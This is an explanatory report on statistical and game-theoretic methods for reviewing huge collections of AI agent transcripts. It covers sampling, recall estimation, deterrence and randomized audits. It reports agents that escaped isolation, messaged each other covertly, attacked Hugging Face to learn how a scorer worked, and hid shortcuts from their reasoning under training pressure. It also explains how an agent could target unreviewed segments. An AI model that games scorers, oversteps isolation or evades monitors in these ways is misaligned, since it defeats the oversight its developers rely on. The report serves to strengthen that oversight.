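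A third system, Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers, flagged more than 40% of the turns in all three incidents. Anthropic does not use them in cybersecurity tests because they flag too much. The tests consist of hacking exercises, so legitimate work would also set them off.

Review teams could score each excerpt once with the agent's reasoning and once without it, and flag the excerpt if either score is high. But the false alarms add up. To keep the total near 5%, each version would need a false positive rate of about 2.5%. At that rate, under the bell-curve assumption, the monitor in the worked example would catch about 76% of the bad excerpts. Together, the two versions would catch about 94% if their misses were independent, but only 76% if they missed exactly the same excerpts, which is worse than the 85% a single version would catch with the whole false-alarm budget.

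## Combining flagged and random review

In the worked example, the monitor flags 17 of the 20 bad excerpts, but reviewers who read only flagged excerpts cannot tell how many bad ones it missed. Reading a random sample of unflagged excerpts lets them estimate that number, but it leaves less time for the flagged excerpts, which are more likely to be bad.

### Why flagged items cannot reveal the misses

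Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that people who review only the items passed on by any filter cannot put a useful upper limit on how many bad items it held back. Two collections could have identical flagged excerpts, while every unflagged excerpt is harmless in one and bad in the other. A reviewer who reads only the flagged excerpts must report the same upper limit on misses for both, and to be correct for the second, that limit must be as large as the whole unflagged pool.

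Even without random review, a team usually has reason to think most unflagged excerpts are harmless, such as the monitor's results on known cases. But known cases may be easier to catch than unknown ones. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged excerpts lets the team check whether most are harmless without relying on known cases.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also calculate the minimum number of unflagged items a reviewer has to read. Suppose the reviewer wants to show that fewer than m of the N₀ unflagged items are bad, using a method with at most a 5% chance of reaching this conclusion when it is false and at least a 95% chance of reaching it when none are bad. If none are bad, the reviewer must read at least 0.9 × N₀/m unflagged items on average, no matter how they are chosen or how many flagged items are also read. In the worked example, showing that there are fewer than ten misses among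 the 9,484 unflagged excerpts takes at least 854 readings on average. A simple random sample with no findings takes about 2,450, so a better method could save at most about two thirds of the reading.

### Weighting each finding

To combine the two kinds of review, the team divides the items into groups by monitor score, for example flagged and unflagged, and draws at random within each group. Every item then has a known chance of selection above zero. The team weights each bad item it finds by one over that chance:

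estimated number of bad items = sum of 1/pᵢ over the bad items found,

where pᵢ is item i's chance of selection. An item with a 10% chance appears in one review out of ten and counts as ten when it does, so it counts once on average. Statisticians call this the Horvitz-Thompson estimator.

Suppose the team has time for 100 excerpts and reads 80 of the 516 flagged ones and 20 of the 9,484 unflagged ones. Each flagged excerpt it reads represents 516/80 = 6.45 flagged excerpts, so it gets that weight. If three of the 80 are bad and none of the 20 are, the team would estimate about 19 bad excerpts among all the flagged ones, close to the true 17. Without weights, it would estimate that 3% of the collection is bad, 15 times the true rate of 0.2%.

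Mohl and colleagues used this design to test how well language models find flaws in benchmarks. They aimed to have people check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts for each benchmark. People confirmed 20 transcripts with unclear requirements for the answer's format, and GPT-5.4 had flagged 14 of them, an apparent recall of 70%. But people had read a much larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the unflagged ones, so each miss had to count about seven times as much as each catch. After this weighting, the estimated recall was 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 51%. The true recall was even lower if the reviewers, who could see the models' verdicts, were led by them to overlook some of the flaws the models missed.

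### What a small random share can show

Each of the 20 unflagged excerpts reviewed in the example represents 474 unflagged excerpts, so finding one bad excerpt among them would give an estimate of about 474 misses when the true number is three. This would happen in about one review out of 160, and nearly all the others would give an estimate of zero. The estimates average to the true number over many reviews, but no single estimate is close to it.

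Reviewers will therefore usually find nothing bad in the 20 excerpts, but by the formula for clean samples, up to 14% of the unflagged excerpts, or about 1,300, could still be bad.

Pooling results from many reviews gives a tighter limit on how many bad excerpts go unflagged. If the team receives 10,000 similar excerpts every day and reads 20 unflagged ones a day, it will have read 3,000 after 150 days. If reviewers find no bad ones and would have recognized any they read, then with 95% confidence the share of unflagged excerpts that are bad is below about 0.1%, or about nine a day. If reviewers recognize only 60% of the bad excerpts they read, the limit rises to about 16 a day.

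The pooled limit applies to the present only if the agent, its tasks and the monitor have stayed much the same. If the developer replaced the model after day 140, only 200 of the 3,000 excerpts would come from the new version. Even if reviewers found nothing in those 200, the rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

The team can also divide the unflagged excerpts by score. Under the bell-curve assumption, the roughly 1,500 excerpts just below the flagging threshold contain about two of the three misses. If reviewers take ten of their 20 unflagged excerpts from this band, their chance of seeing a miss rises from 0.6% to about 1.5%. The other ten should come from the lowest-scoring excerpts, because an excerpt containing a trick the monitor doesn't detect may score very low.

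Dividing the sample to focus on near misses makes reviewers more likely to find problems, but it weakens what they can conclude if they find none. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculate a separate upper limit for each band, splitting the 5% allowance for error between the bands, and add the limits in proportion to each band's size. With ten clean excerpts from each band, the limit on the overall unflagged rate rises from 14% to 31%.

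### Putting a lower limit on recall

Samples from both pools can also show how good the monitor is. The flagged sample gives a lower limit on the number of bad items the monitor caught, and the unflagged sample gives an upper limit on the number it missed. The monitor's recall is then at least

lowest plausible number caught / (lowest plausible number caught + highest plausible number missed).

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give an example with 100,000 sentences, of which a filter selects 30,000 for review. People read 500 of the selected sentences and find 100 relevant ones, then read 300 of the excluded sentences and find none. The filter caught at least 4,983 relevant sentences and missed at most 853, so its recall is at least 85.3%, with 95% confidence. If one of the 300 excluded sentences had been relevant, the upper bound on misses would have risen to 1,287 and the lower bound on recall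 would have fallen to about 79%.

Rare misbehavior makes this much harder. In the running example, true recall is 85%, but when reviewers find three bad excerpts among 80 flagged ones and none among 20 unflagged ones, the minimum recall they can guarantee is less than 1%. After 150 such days, they would have found about 395 bad excerpts among 12,000 flagged ones. If they still had found none among the 3,000 unflagged ones, they could guarantee a recall of at least about 57%.

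Estimating recall directly takes many confirmed cases. Mohl and colleagues aimed for 100 and note that finding them at random would mean reading about 1,000 transcripts if 10% had the flaw. At the running example's rate of 0.2%, it would take about 50,000. Even after reading extra flagged transcripts, they confirmed 10 to 62 cases of each type of flaw.

These guarantees hold only if the team finalizes the monitor and its threshold before looking at the human verdicts. If reviewers find a missed case and someone rewrites the monitor's instructions to catch it, the old sample is no longer a fair test of the new monitor. The team can use those verdicts to improve the monitor, but it needs a fresh sample to test the result.

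### Using predictions without trusting them

So far, the monitor's scores have only determined which excerpts people read. Augmented inverse-probability weighting, or AIPW, also uses them in the estimate itself. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, apply it to agents whose success rates are usually estimated by a language model acting as a judge. Their estimate is

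(1/n) × sum over all n items of [mᵢ + (Rᵢ/pᵢ)(Yᵢ − mᵢ)].

Here mᵢ is the predicted outcome for item i, based on the judge's verdict and features such as record length. Yᵢ is the human verdict, and Rᵢ is 1 if a person read the item and 0 otherwise. Every item contributes its prediction, and items that people read also contribute a correction.

Suppose the predicted success rate for 1,000 runs averages 70%. People read a random 120 of those runs and find that the actual success rate is 10 percentage points below the average prediction for those 120. The estimated success rate for all 1,000 runs is then 60%.

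Bad predictions make the estimate noisier but do not bias it, provided that the reviewers' verdicts are right, the chances of selection are known and no item's prediction uses its own human verdict. Because Rᵢ/pᵢ averages 1, the formula adds each prediction once and subtracts it once on average, which leaves the human verdict. The sampling error depends on how far the verdicts differ from the predictions, so good predictions reduce how much reviewers need to read.

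The alternative is to measure a monitor's error rates once and use them to correct its results everywhere, as in the formula for estimating a base rate from the share of flagged items. Ameur and colleagues show that this can fail when error rates depend on the kind of record. They cite an earlier analysis of web agents in which three judges recognized 84% to 88% of successful runs among the shortest third of records, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. In their own simulation of four agents, the one-time correction was biased by up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. AIPW with randomly chosen human labels kept the bias below 0.3 points.

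A second simulation had 48 kinds of trajectory. With human labels on a random 12% of episodes, AIPW estimates were off by 1.8 to 2.0 percentage points on average. A correction that used separate error rates for each kind was off by 18.8 points with 600 labeled examples and by 7.7 points with 4,800. Ameur and colleagues do not report how many episodes the 12% came from, so the comparison does not show which method needs fewer labels. They have also not yet tested the method on real agents with live judges.

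AIPW is likely to help less with rare misbehavior, because the monitor predicts almost no chance of misbehavior for the excerpts it misses. If a person finds one of these among the 20 unflagged excerpts, the correction is nearly 1 and its weight is 474, so the estimate rises almost as much as it would without the predictions.

Predictions can also guide which items people read. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) has people label more of the items a model is uncertain about, then weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. The weights are needed because simply averaging labels chosen this way can introduce selection bias (*Pro-Active Inference*, 2026). *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) similarly assigns fewer human reviews to groups where the judge predicts human ratings well. This saves the most reviews when the judge's accuracy differs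 a lot between groups.

The savings depend on how well the model's uncertainty predicts its errors. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) reports that poor uncertainty scores can make the estimates very noisy, partly because they give some items extreme chances of selection. A monitor that overlooks a trick while reporting low uncertainty would create this problem. Even the largest possible gain can be small. In one simulation by Ameur and colleagues, uniform random selection gave a variance only about 8% higher than the best possible allocation.

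### Stopping early

If a team checks its results repeatedly and stops reading as soon as the evidence looks strong enough, the result can be invalid. Suppose a team restarts its count whenever it finds a bad excerpt and reports success once it has read 3,000 clean ones in a row. It will eventually report success even if the true rate of bad excerpts is well above 0.1%.

Ordinary confidence intervals have the same weakness. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 reviews, recalculating a 95% interval after every episode, up to 3,000 episodes. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the reviews. A confidence sequence, a series of intervals designed to be valid simultaneously, did so in 99.5%. Its intervals were wider on average, and the guarantee again holds only if the agent stays the same.

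Financial auditors also want to stop early, since checking a single transaction can take a lot of work. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to estimate what fraction of a company's reported money is misstated. The auditor draws one transaction at a time, updates the range of plausible fractions and stops when the range is narrow enough, for example five percentage points wide.

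The method tests each possible fraction by betting against it. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets at odds that would be fair if that fraction were correct. If it is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The auditor can therefore reject a fraction once the gambler reaches $20, no matter how often anyone has checked.

The same idea works for transcripts. To test the claim that at least 1% of unflagged excerpts are bad, the gambler could stake everything on each excerpt being harmless. Each harmless excerpt multiplies the money by 1/0.99, and a bad one loses all of it. The gambler reaches $20 after 299 harmless excerpts, the same number as in the earlier sample-size table. If the gambler stakes only half the money each time, reaching $20 takes 595 harmless excerpts, but a bad excerpt no longer ends the test. If one excerpt is bad, reaching $20 takes 733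 harmless ones.

Shekhar and colleagues sample transactions randomly, in proportion to their reported value. In their simulations, this let the auditor stop earlier than uniform sampling did, especially when a few transactions held most of the money. A team reviewing agents could similarly sample excerpts in proportion to how much damage the agent could have done, but it would then be estimating a share of potential damage rather than of excerpts.

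They also use an AI system's predictions about which transactions are misstated. If the predictions are known to be accurate, the method can use them to determine which transactions the auditor draws. Otherwise, it adjusts the estimate according to how well the predictions have matched the auditor's findings so far. Accurate predictions shortened the simulated audits considerably, and the method learned to ignore uninformative ones.

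### Splitting the budget

The best split between flagged and unflagged excerpts depends on the aim of the review. The table compares four ways to divide 100 readings a day in the running example, assuming that reviewers recognize every bad excerpt they read. The third column gives the standard error, after 150 days, of the estimated number of bad excerpts per day. The true number is 20.

| Daily readings | Chance of finding a bad excerpt each day | Standard error after 150 days | Lowest chance that any excerpt is read |
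|---|---|---|---|
| 100 flagged | 98% | No valid estimate of the total | 0 |
| 80 flagged, 20 unflagged | 95% | 3.2 | 0.2% |
| 35 flagged, 65 unflagged | 71% | 2.1 | 0.7% |
| 100 from the full list | 18% | 3.6 | 1% |

To find incidents, the team should use nearly all its readings on flagged excerpts, starting with the highest scores. Moving 20 readings to the unflagged pool lowers the daily chance of finding an incident by only three percentage points, a small loss in exchange for some protection against a blind spot in the flagging.

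For estimating how common misbehavior is, the 35/65 split is best. It follows a rule called Neyman allocation, which divides the readings in proportion to

number of items in the group × √(q(1 − q)),

where q is the share of the group that is bad. This gives about 92 for the flagged group and 169 for the unflagged one. Although very few unflagged excerpts are bad, there are 18 times as many of them, so uncertainty about their rate matters more.

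The rule requires an estimate of q for the unflagged group, which the team does not know in advance. A team that assumes its monitor missed nothing would set q to zero and read no unflagged excerpts. Ameur and colleagues avoid this by setting a minimum chance of selection for every item and using a first round of random reading to estimate the rest.

The last column matters most for discouraging misbehavior, because an agent that can avoid being flagged faces only random review. Drawing from the full list gives the highest minimum, 1%, but finds far fewer incidents.

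Tax authorities have to balance similar aims. The US Internal Revenue Service audits about 15,000 randomly selected returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and separately audits suspicious-looking returns to recover money. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used data from past random audits to test whether one set of audits could do both. Choosing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment recovered a lot of money, but a model trained on those audits gave substantially biased estimates of total underpayment. Adding even a small share of random audits greatly reduced the bias but did not guarantee that it was eliminated.

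Their own method can first take some of the returns with the highest predicted underpayment. It then groups returns by predicted underpayment, picks groups at random, favoring those with higher average predictions, and draws returns at random within them. Because every return has a known chance of selection, weighting removes the bias. The method recovered about as much money as the alternatives, but its estimates varied more. A review team could do the same with monitor scores, though a fixed split is easier to run and check because each excerpt's chance of selection can be calculated from two counts.

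## When the agent can anticipate the review

The detection formulas treat the location of misbehavior as fixed before reviewers choose what to read. An agent that can predict their choice might behave well in the parts they will read and badly elsewhere, and the formulas would then overstate the chance of catching it. Reviewers can guard against this by choosing some of the excerpts at random.

### Why chance helps

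If reviewers always read only the end of a transcript, an agent that expects this can misbehave earlier without being seen. A more elaborate rule, such as reading the excerpts with the most error messages, has the same weakness if the agent can work out which excerpts the rule selects.

If the reviewer randomly selects five of the 100 excerpts, as in the running example, the excerpts' chances of being read average 5%, even if some are more likely to be selected than others. The lowest chance cannot exceed the average, so no method can guarantee every excerpt more than a 5% chance of review. Drawing all excerpts with equal probability gives each one exactly that chance, so even an agent that knows the method cannot find an excerpt that is less likely to be read than the others.

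The reviewer should draw the sample of excerpts after the agent has finished and the record can no longer change. Drawing it earlier gives the same protection only if the selection stays secret until the agent finishes.

If reviewers recognize 60% of the misbehavior they read, a 5% chance of review means a 3% chance of catching a single bad excerpt. Whether that discourages misbehavior depends on what the agent stands to gain and lose.

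### The inspection game

In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources and a party who may break a rule each choose a strategy that takes the other's into account. Researchers began using these games to study arms control in the 1960s and later applied them to tax compliance. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies one to two AI models, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides which answers need a closer check.

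Misbehaving, for example by giving a persuasive wrong answer, brings the solver a gain g, which it keeps even if the auditor catches it. Getting caught costs it L. If the auditor checks a share a of the answers, misbehaving changes the solver's average payoff by

g − aL.

This is positive when a is below g/L and negative when a is above it.

The auditor earns c for each catch. Every check costs it k, plus a further f if the answer turns out to be fine. If the solver behaves well with probability b, a check brings the auditor on average

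(1 − b)c − bf − k,

which is zero when b = (c − k)/(c + f).

In equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its behavior alone. If misbehaving benefited the solver on average, it would always misbehave, and the auditor would respond by checking everything. If misbehaving never benefited the solver, it would always behave well, and the auditor would stop checking. The only equilibrium is where the solver's average gain from misbehaving and the auditor's average gain from checking are both zero. The table assumes that a catch is worth 5 to the auditor and that checking a good answer carries no extra penalty.

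| Gain from misbehaving | Loss when caught | Cost of a check | Audit rate | Good behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 80% |
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 5% | 80% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 10% | 90% |

Doubling the solver's loss halves the audit rate and leaves good behavior unchanged. If the auditor kept checking 10% of answers after the loss doubled, the solver would stop misbehaving. Checks would then find nothing, so the auditor would check less often, until the rate fell to 5% and misbehaving was worth as much to the solver as before. Halving the effort a check takes does improve behavior, because checking is then worthwhile even when misbehavior is rarer. The political scientist George Tsebelis described this pattern around 1990, and it is now called the paradox of penalties.

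The result assumes that the auditor cares only about its own catches and costs. A review team might act this way if its managers cut the budget whenever several months pass without a finding. A team that also valued preventing misbehavior, or knowing how common it is, would have reason to keep reviewing.

Real behavior may also differ from the equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which higher penalties reduced inspection, as the theory predicts, but people also broke the rules less often than it predicts. The equilibrium is also not stable, so two parties that adjust gradually may circle it without settling.

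Imperfect reviewers have to check more. In an extended version of the model, the required audit rate is g/L divided by the difference between the share of bad answers reviewers catch and the share of good answers they wrongly flag. If these shares are 60% and 2%, the rate rises from 10% to about 17%. False accusations weaken deterrence because the solver can be punished even when it behaves well.

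### Committing to a review rate

A review team can avoid the paradox by committing to a review rate in advance and keeping to it even when reviews find nothing. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 10, a solver that misbehaves will lose on average at any rate above 10%, and raising the loss to 20 lowers that threshold to 5%. A heavier penalty then lets the team read less without making the solver behave worse.

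In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study this kind of commitment for organizations that check claims, such as benefit offices. They prove that higher penalties or cheaper audits can only help an organization that announces its audit rates in advance. In one of their examples, an honest claim pays 1, a false one pays 2, and getting caught costs 4. At an audit rate of p, a false claim is worth 2 − 4p on average, so at 25% it pays as much as an honest one. Das and colleagues assume that claimants who are indifferent between the two will do whatever is worst for the organization, so the rate has to be slightly above 25% to deter false claims.

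Higher audit rates are not always better. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who can improve a credit score by earning a credential, at a cost of 0.6, or by faking a statement of assets, at a cost of 0.2. Getting caught costs 2. At an audit rate of 5%, faking costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 on average, so the applicant fakes the statement. At 40%, faking costs 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. By the same arithmetic, 20% would be enough. Audits beyond that rate add costs and false accusations but prevent no more fakes by this applicant.

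It is hard to keep committing to a review rate because a rate that deters violations leaves reviewers with nothing to find, which can make the reviews look like a waste of money. Agarwal and colleagues point to two remedies from economics. An organization can assign monitoring to a separate supervisor with its own rewards, though the supervisor may then collude with those it oversees. It can also test the supervisor with staged violations, much as a team plants known cases among the excerpts its reviewers read.

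The inspected party also has to believe that reviews happen. In Lukyanov (2026), *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, a firm does not know whether its inspector can audit regularly. Each period without an audit makes the firm doubt this more, and after enough of these periods it breaks the rules, even if the inspector is capable and trying as hard as possible.

Suppose an agent thinks its reviewers are equally likely to read 10% or 1% of records, for an average of 5.5%. After 20 records in a row without a review, the lower rate is almost seven times as likely as the higher one, and the expected rate falls to 2.2%. A team can slow this decline by disclosing its reviews, including those that found nothing. An agent that starts every run without memory could not keep track of unreviewed records, but it might learn about review rates from documents or in training.

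### A solver and an auditor trained together

Agarwal and colleagues tested their approach by training two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder, a small coding model. The solver wrote a program or declined the task. The auditor then wrote a test that it expected the program to fail, or raised no objection. The researchers ran a separate set of tests to check whether the program was correct.

In the main version, a controller changed both models' rewards over 80 rounds, favoring the rewards that had recently produced the best results. Before training, the solver gave a wrong program in 61.9% of its attempts at held-out tasks.

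| Training method | Wrong programs after training |
|---|---|
| Rewards that change over time | 28.6% |
| Fixed rewards for both models, default values | 59.8% |
| Fixed rewards for both models, right or wrong only | 60.8% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |

Much of the improvement came from declining more tasks. The solver mostly declined tasks it would have failed. When the researchers forced it to answer those tasks, 86% of its programs failed, compared with 58% when they forced it to answer every task. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the solver wrote wrong programs for 56.75% of tasks with the changing rewards, compared with 84% with the right-or-wrong rewards. But it also solved fewer of these problems, because it declined so many.

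Under the default fixed rewards, the auditor almost stopped objecting, and at a check partway through training it raised no objection to 99.7% of programs. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the inspection game's problem, in which checking became less worthwhile as correct programs became more common. Yet more than half of the solver's attempts at held-out tasks were still wrong at the end of training, so there were many errors left to catch. The details of the rewards probably mattered too, because the auditor was not penalized for staying silent about a wrong program, while the penalty for an invalid test was twice the reward for a catch.

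The researchers trained each version only once, and most of the errors were probably ordinary mistakes. Tests can also settle whether a program is correct, but they can rarely settle whether the conduct recorded in a transcript is correct.

Agarwal and colleagues propose, but have not yet tested, a second source of review to keep an auditor from staying silent. A judge, who could be a person, examines every flagged answer and a random share of the unflagged ones. The random selection is made after the answer and the flag are final, and neither model can see it. If the judge finds an error in an unflagged answer, it can count against both the solver and the auditor.

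This random review guarantees that some misses are found, but it may do little to deter them. Suppose the monitor has 85% recall and a 5% false positive rate, as in the worked example, and the judge sees 1% of unflagged answers, recognizes 60% of the bad answers and wrongly condemns 2% of the good ones. Misbehaving then raises the chance of punishment by about 51 percentage points, which is more than enough to deter it when the loss is ten times the gain. For a trick that the monitor never flags, the increase is only about half a percentage point, so the loss would have to be more than 200 times the gain to make the trick unprofitable.

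### Reading more where the harm could be greater

Giving every segment of a record the same chance of review is best when misbehavior would be equally harmful in any of them. If one segment contains payments and another only formatting changes, the team should give the payments a higher chance.

Suppose misbehavior in three segments could cause harm of 10, 5 and 1, and the team can review only one of them. Suppose also that a review prevents the harm, for instance because it takes place before the agent's changes go live. The expected unreviewed harm in a segment is then

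hᵢ(1 − pᵢ),

where hᵢ is the possible harm and pᵢ the chance of review. An agent that knows these chances and wants to do as much damage as possible will choose the segment where this number is highest, so the team should make the highest number as low as it can.

| Method | Chances of review | Expected unreviewed harm | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most harmful segment | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0, 5, 1 | 5 |
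| Equal chances | 33%, 33%, 33% | 6.67, 3.33, 0.67 | 6.67 |
| In proportion to harm | 62.5%, 31.25%, 6.25% | 3.75, 3.44, 0.94 | 3.75 |
| Lowest worst case | 67%, 33%, 0% | 3.33, 3.33, 1 | 3.33 |

The last row comes from making the first two segments equally attractive targets. If p is the chance of reviewing the first, then 10(1 − p) = 5p, so p = 2/3, and the expected harm in each is 3.33. Any shift of review from one to the other would raise the expected harm in the segment that gets less review. The third segment gets no review because an attack there would do a harm of only 1, which is below 3.33.

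A segment with no chance of review is risky if the team has underestimated its harm. Guaranteeing the third segment a 5% chance of review changes the best split to 65%, 30% and 5%, and raises the worst case only slightly, from 3.33 to 3.5.

The less reliably reviewers recognize misbehavior, the more often they should read the segment where it could do the most harm. If they recognize only 60% of the misbehavior they read, the best strategy is to read the first segment with probability 8/9 and the second with probability 1/9, which gives a worst-case expected harm of 4.67.

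The same logic appears in audit games, in which an organization sets audit rates, and sometimes penalties, for people who will respond to them. Near-optimal policies in the model by Das and colleagues leave claims for small amounts unaudited. Above a cutoff, they set the audit rates so that all false claims are about equally attractive. The audit rate for a claim is

(payment − u) / penalty,

where u is what a false claim is worth on average. The rates in the three-segment example have the same form, (h − 3.33)/h. The difference is that Das and colleagues start from what a cheat could gain, while the example starts from the harm a cheat could do. A review team usually knows more about possible harm, since it can see which accounts and files an agent had access to, but seldom knows what an agent would gain.

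Das and colleagues also find that, under certain assumptions, adjusting the rates after seeing the claims brings no advantage over fixing them beforehand. A team may therefore lose little by setting a simple schedule in advance. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that when the same misbehavior can take several overlapping routes, finding the best way to divide a fixed budget is computationally intractable in general. A large team would then have to approximate the best division.

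### Models that failed to choose at random

A team might ask a language model to make the random selection, since a model is already processing the records. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested whether this works in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*. They told four models to send about 1% of customer requests to human review, at random and regardless of content. Each request had a random identifier, a long string of letters and digits.

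| Model | Requests selected out of 1,008 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 |

In a true 1% draw from 1,008 requests, the chance of selecting none is about 1 in 25,000. GPT-6 Sol came close to the 1% target, but it chose requests by their identifiers. When Ezaki and colleagues repeated the test with new requests, it selected 17 of the 18 whose identifiers met a simple numerical condition and none of the other 990. A manager who checked only the selection rate would have missed this pattern. Someone who knew the condition and could influence the identifiers could have predicted nearly every choice.

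The four models did no better when the requests had no identifiers, selecting none of 384. They also selected nothing when told to ignore all fields of the request.

Using several models might not solve the problem. In another test, each agent in a group of four GPT-6 Sol agents had to choose an option with probability 1/3, independently of the others. When all four saw the same identifier, they made the same choice in 61% of groups, compared with the 18% expected from independent choices.

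When the researchers gave the models a random number with each request, all four followed it in at least 1,004 of 1,008 cases and selected all six requests whose numbers called for review. Six requests are too few to show how reliably a model would follow rare draws in regular use.

Ezaki and colleagues recommend generating the random numbers in trusted code, where the people or agents under review can neither see nor influence them in advance. Letting that code select the records, without a model, is simpler still. The team should also check whether anything visible in a record, such as its number, time or length, predicts whether it gets selected.

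### When findings go back into training

Developers can use what reviewers find to train the next version of a model, for instance by penalizing the shortcuts reviewers caught. This may reduce the misbehavior, but it may also teach the model to leave out the evidence reviewers used to recognize it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a case of this. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

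A team that judged progress by the model's reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the problem was getting worse. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This supports Google's explanation that penalizing the reasoning made the model stop mentioning them, although the evidence comes from only two small runs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

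Reviewers are most exposed to this problem when they depend on the reasoning to understand what happened, as METR's monitors did for sandbagging. A recognition rate measured before such training could greatly overstate the rate afterward. Developers can limit the damage by basing penalties only on actions and results. Even then, training may favor kinds of misbehavior that reviewers do not recognize, because those escape the penalty. A team should therefore keep some random reviews out of training and use them only to measure how common misbehavior is.

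### Deterrence without fear

Inspection games were developed for people and organizations that weigh a possible punishment before they act. An AI agent may not do this. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" more narrowly, to mean that a model has an incentive toward a behavior only if training makes that behavior more likely.

Part of the theory still applies to training. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 10, a model that misbehaves in training gains 0.5 on average if reviewers check 5% of its work, and loses 0.5 if they check 15%. Training therefore tends to make the misbehavior more common at 5% and less common at 15%, even if the model never thinks about review.

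But training can act only on behavior that occurs during training. If a model misbehaves in one of every 10,000 training episodes and reviewers check 10% of episodes, they will see an example about once in 100,000 episodes. So few examples might hardly change the model, whereas a person can decide against a crime just from hearing about the penalty. Reviewing finished work also won't change the model that did it unless the developer trains that model again.

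Random selection is still useful in training, but for a different reason than in the inspection game. If the episodes that reviewers check look different from the rest, a model can learn to behave well only in those. If reviewers choose episodes at random, nothing in an episode indicates whether it could lead to a penalty, so training gives the model no basis for treating checked and unchecked episodes differently.

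Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a model's traits more or less common. These measurements suit trained systems better than the equilibrium of an inspection game does, because they don't depend on the model calculating its best response.

Some agents reason about oversight while they work and can form beliefs about who will read their transcripts, as happened in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A deterrence model may then describe part of their behavior. But any deterrent effect would depend on the review rate the agent expects, which may differ from the actual rate, and on whether the consequences of getting caught matter to the agent's goals. Without testing how an agent behaves when it expects different review rates, a team has little basis for claiming that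 its reviews deter that agent.

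## Two investigations of very large transcript collections

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The reviews that followed covered far more material than people could read, so software and AI models chose most of what people saw. A person finds misbehavior in such a collection only if the collection includes the record, the automated filters pass it on, someone reads the relevant part, and that reader recognizes the problem:

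P(finding) = c × f × s × r.

Each factor is the chance that the misbehavior passes one of these four stages, given that it passed the earlier ones. If all four are 90%, the chance of a finding is 66%. If the collection leaves out the record, c is zero and careful reading cannot help.

### Collecting the Hugging Face records

The OpenAI incident began during ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to break into software through a specified flaw. Many of the tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat the automated scorer. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to leave messages in a shared software store. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

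Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI first gave Wijk and colleagues about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit, it added an overlapping set of 1,196, found by searching for the message board's location. The combined total was about 1,300 transcripts, each with the agent's reasoning. The investigators also had a copy of the message board, whose 1.2 million entries amounted to more than 70,000 messages and files.

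A search for signs of intrusion mostly finds agents that did what OpenAI already knew about. A search for the board's location also finds agents that used the board for something else. Both searches selected agents connected with the incident, so the transcripts cannot show how common misbehavior was among the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched.

The investigators used the copy of the board to estimate how much was missing from the transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. The transcripts contained only a bit over 90% of that activity, because most lacked a little of what the agent had done. A sample of 100 is small for such claims. It supports a share above 95%, with 95% confidence, only if the investigators matched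 at least 99 of the messages to agents in the set. The check also covers only this board, and agents sometimes communicated elsewhere, though the investigators think this was a small minority of the traffic.

### Leaving the reading to AI agents

Even if the transcripts averaged 2 million tokens each, one person would need about 130,000 hours to read them all once, or more than 60 years of full-time work. AI models could process them in under seven minutes at the highest rate OpenAI allowed, 400 million tokens a minute. The investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits, or about $300 per transcript.

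Analysis agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did most of the reading, often directing several layers of sub-agents. The analysis agents looked for patterns, sorted messages into categories, and picked a small number of transcript snippets, with the related board messages, for people to inspect.

Snippets chosen this way can show that something happened, but not how often, because the chance of selecting each one is unknown. For some questions, the investigators drew random samples instead. They found that nine of 30 randomly chosen trajectories came from agents whose assignments traced back to a single coordinating agent, which gives an estimate of 30% (95% confidence interval about 15% to 49%).

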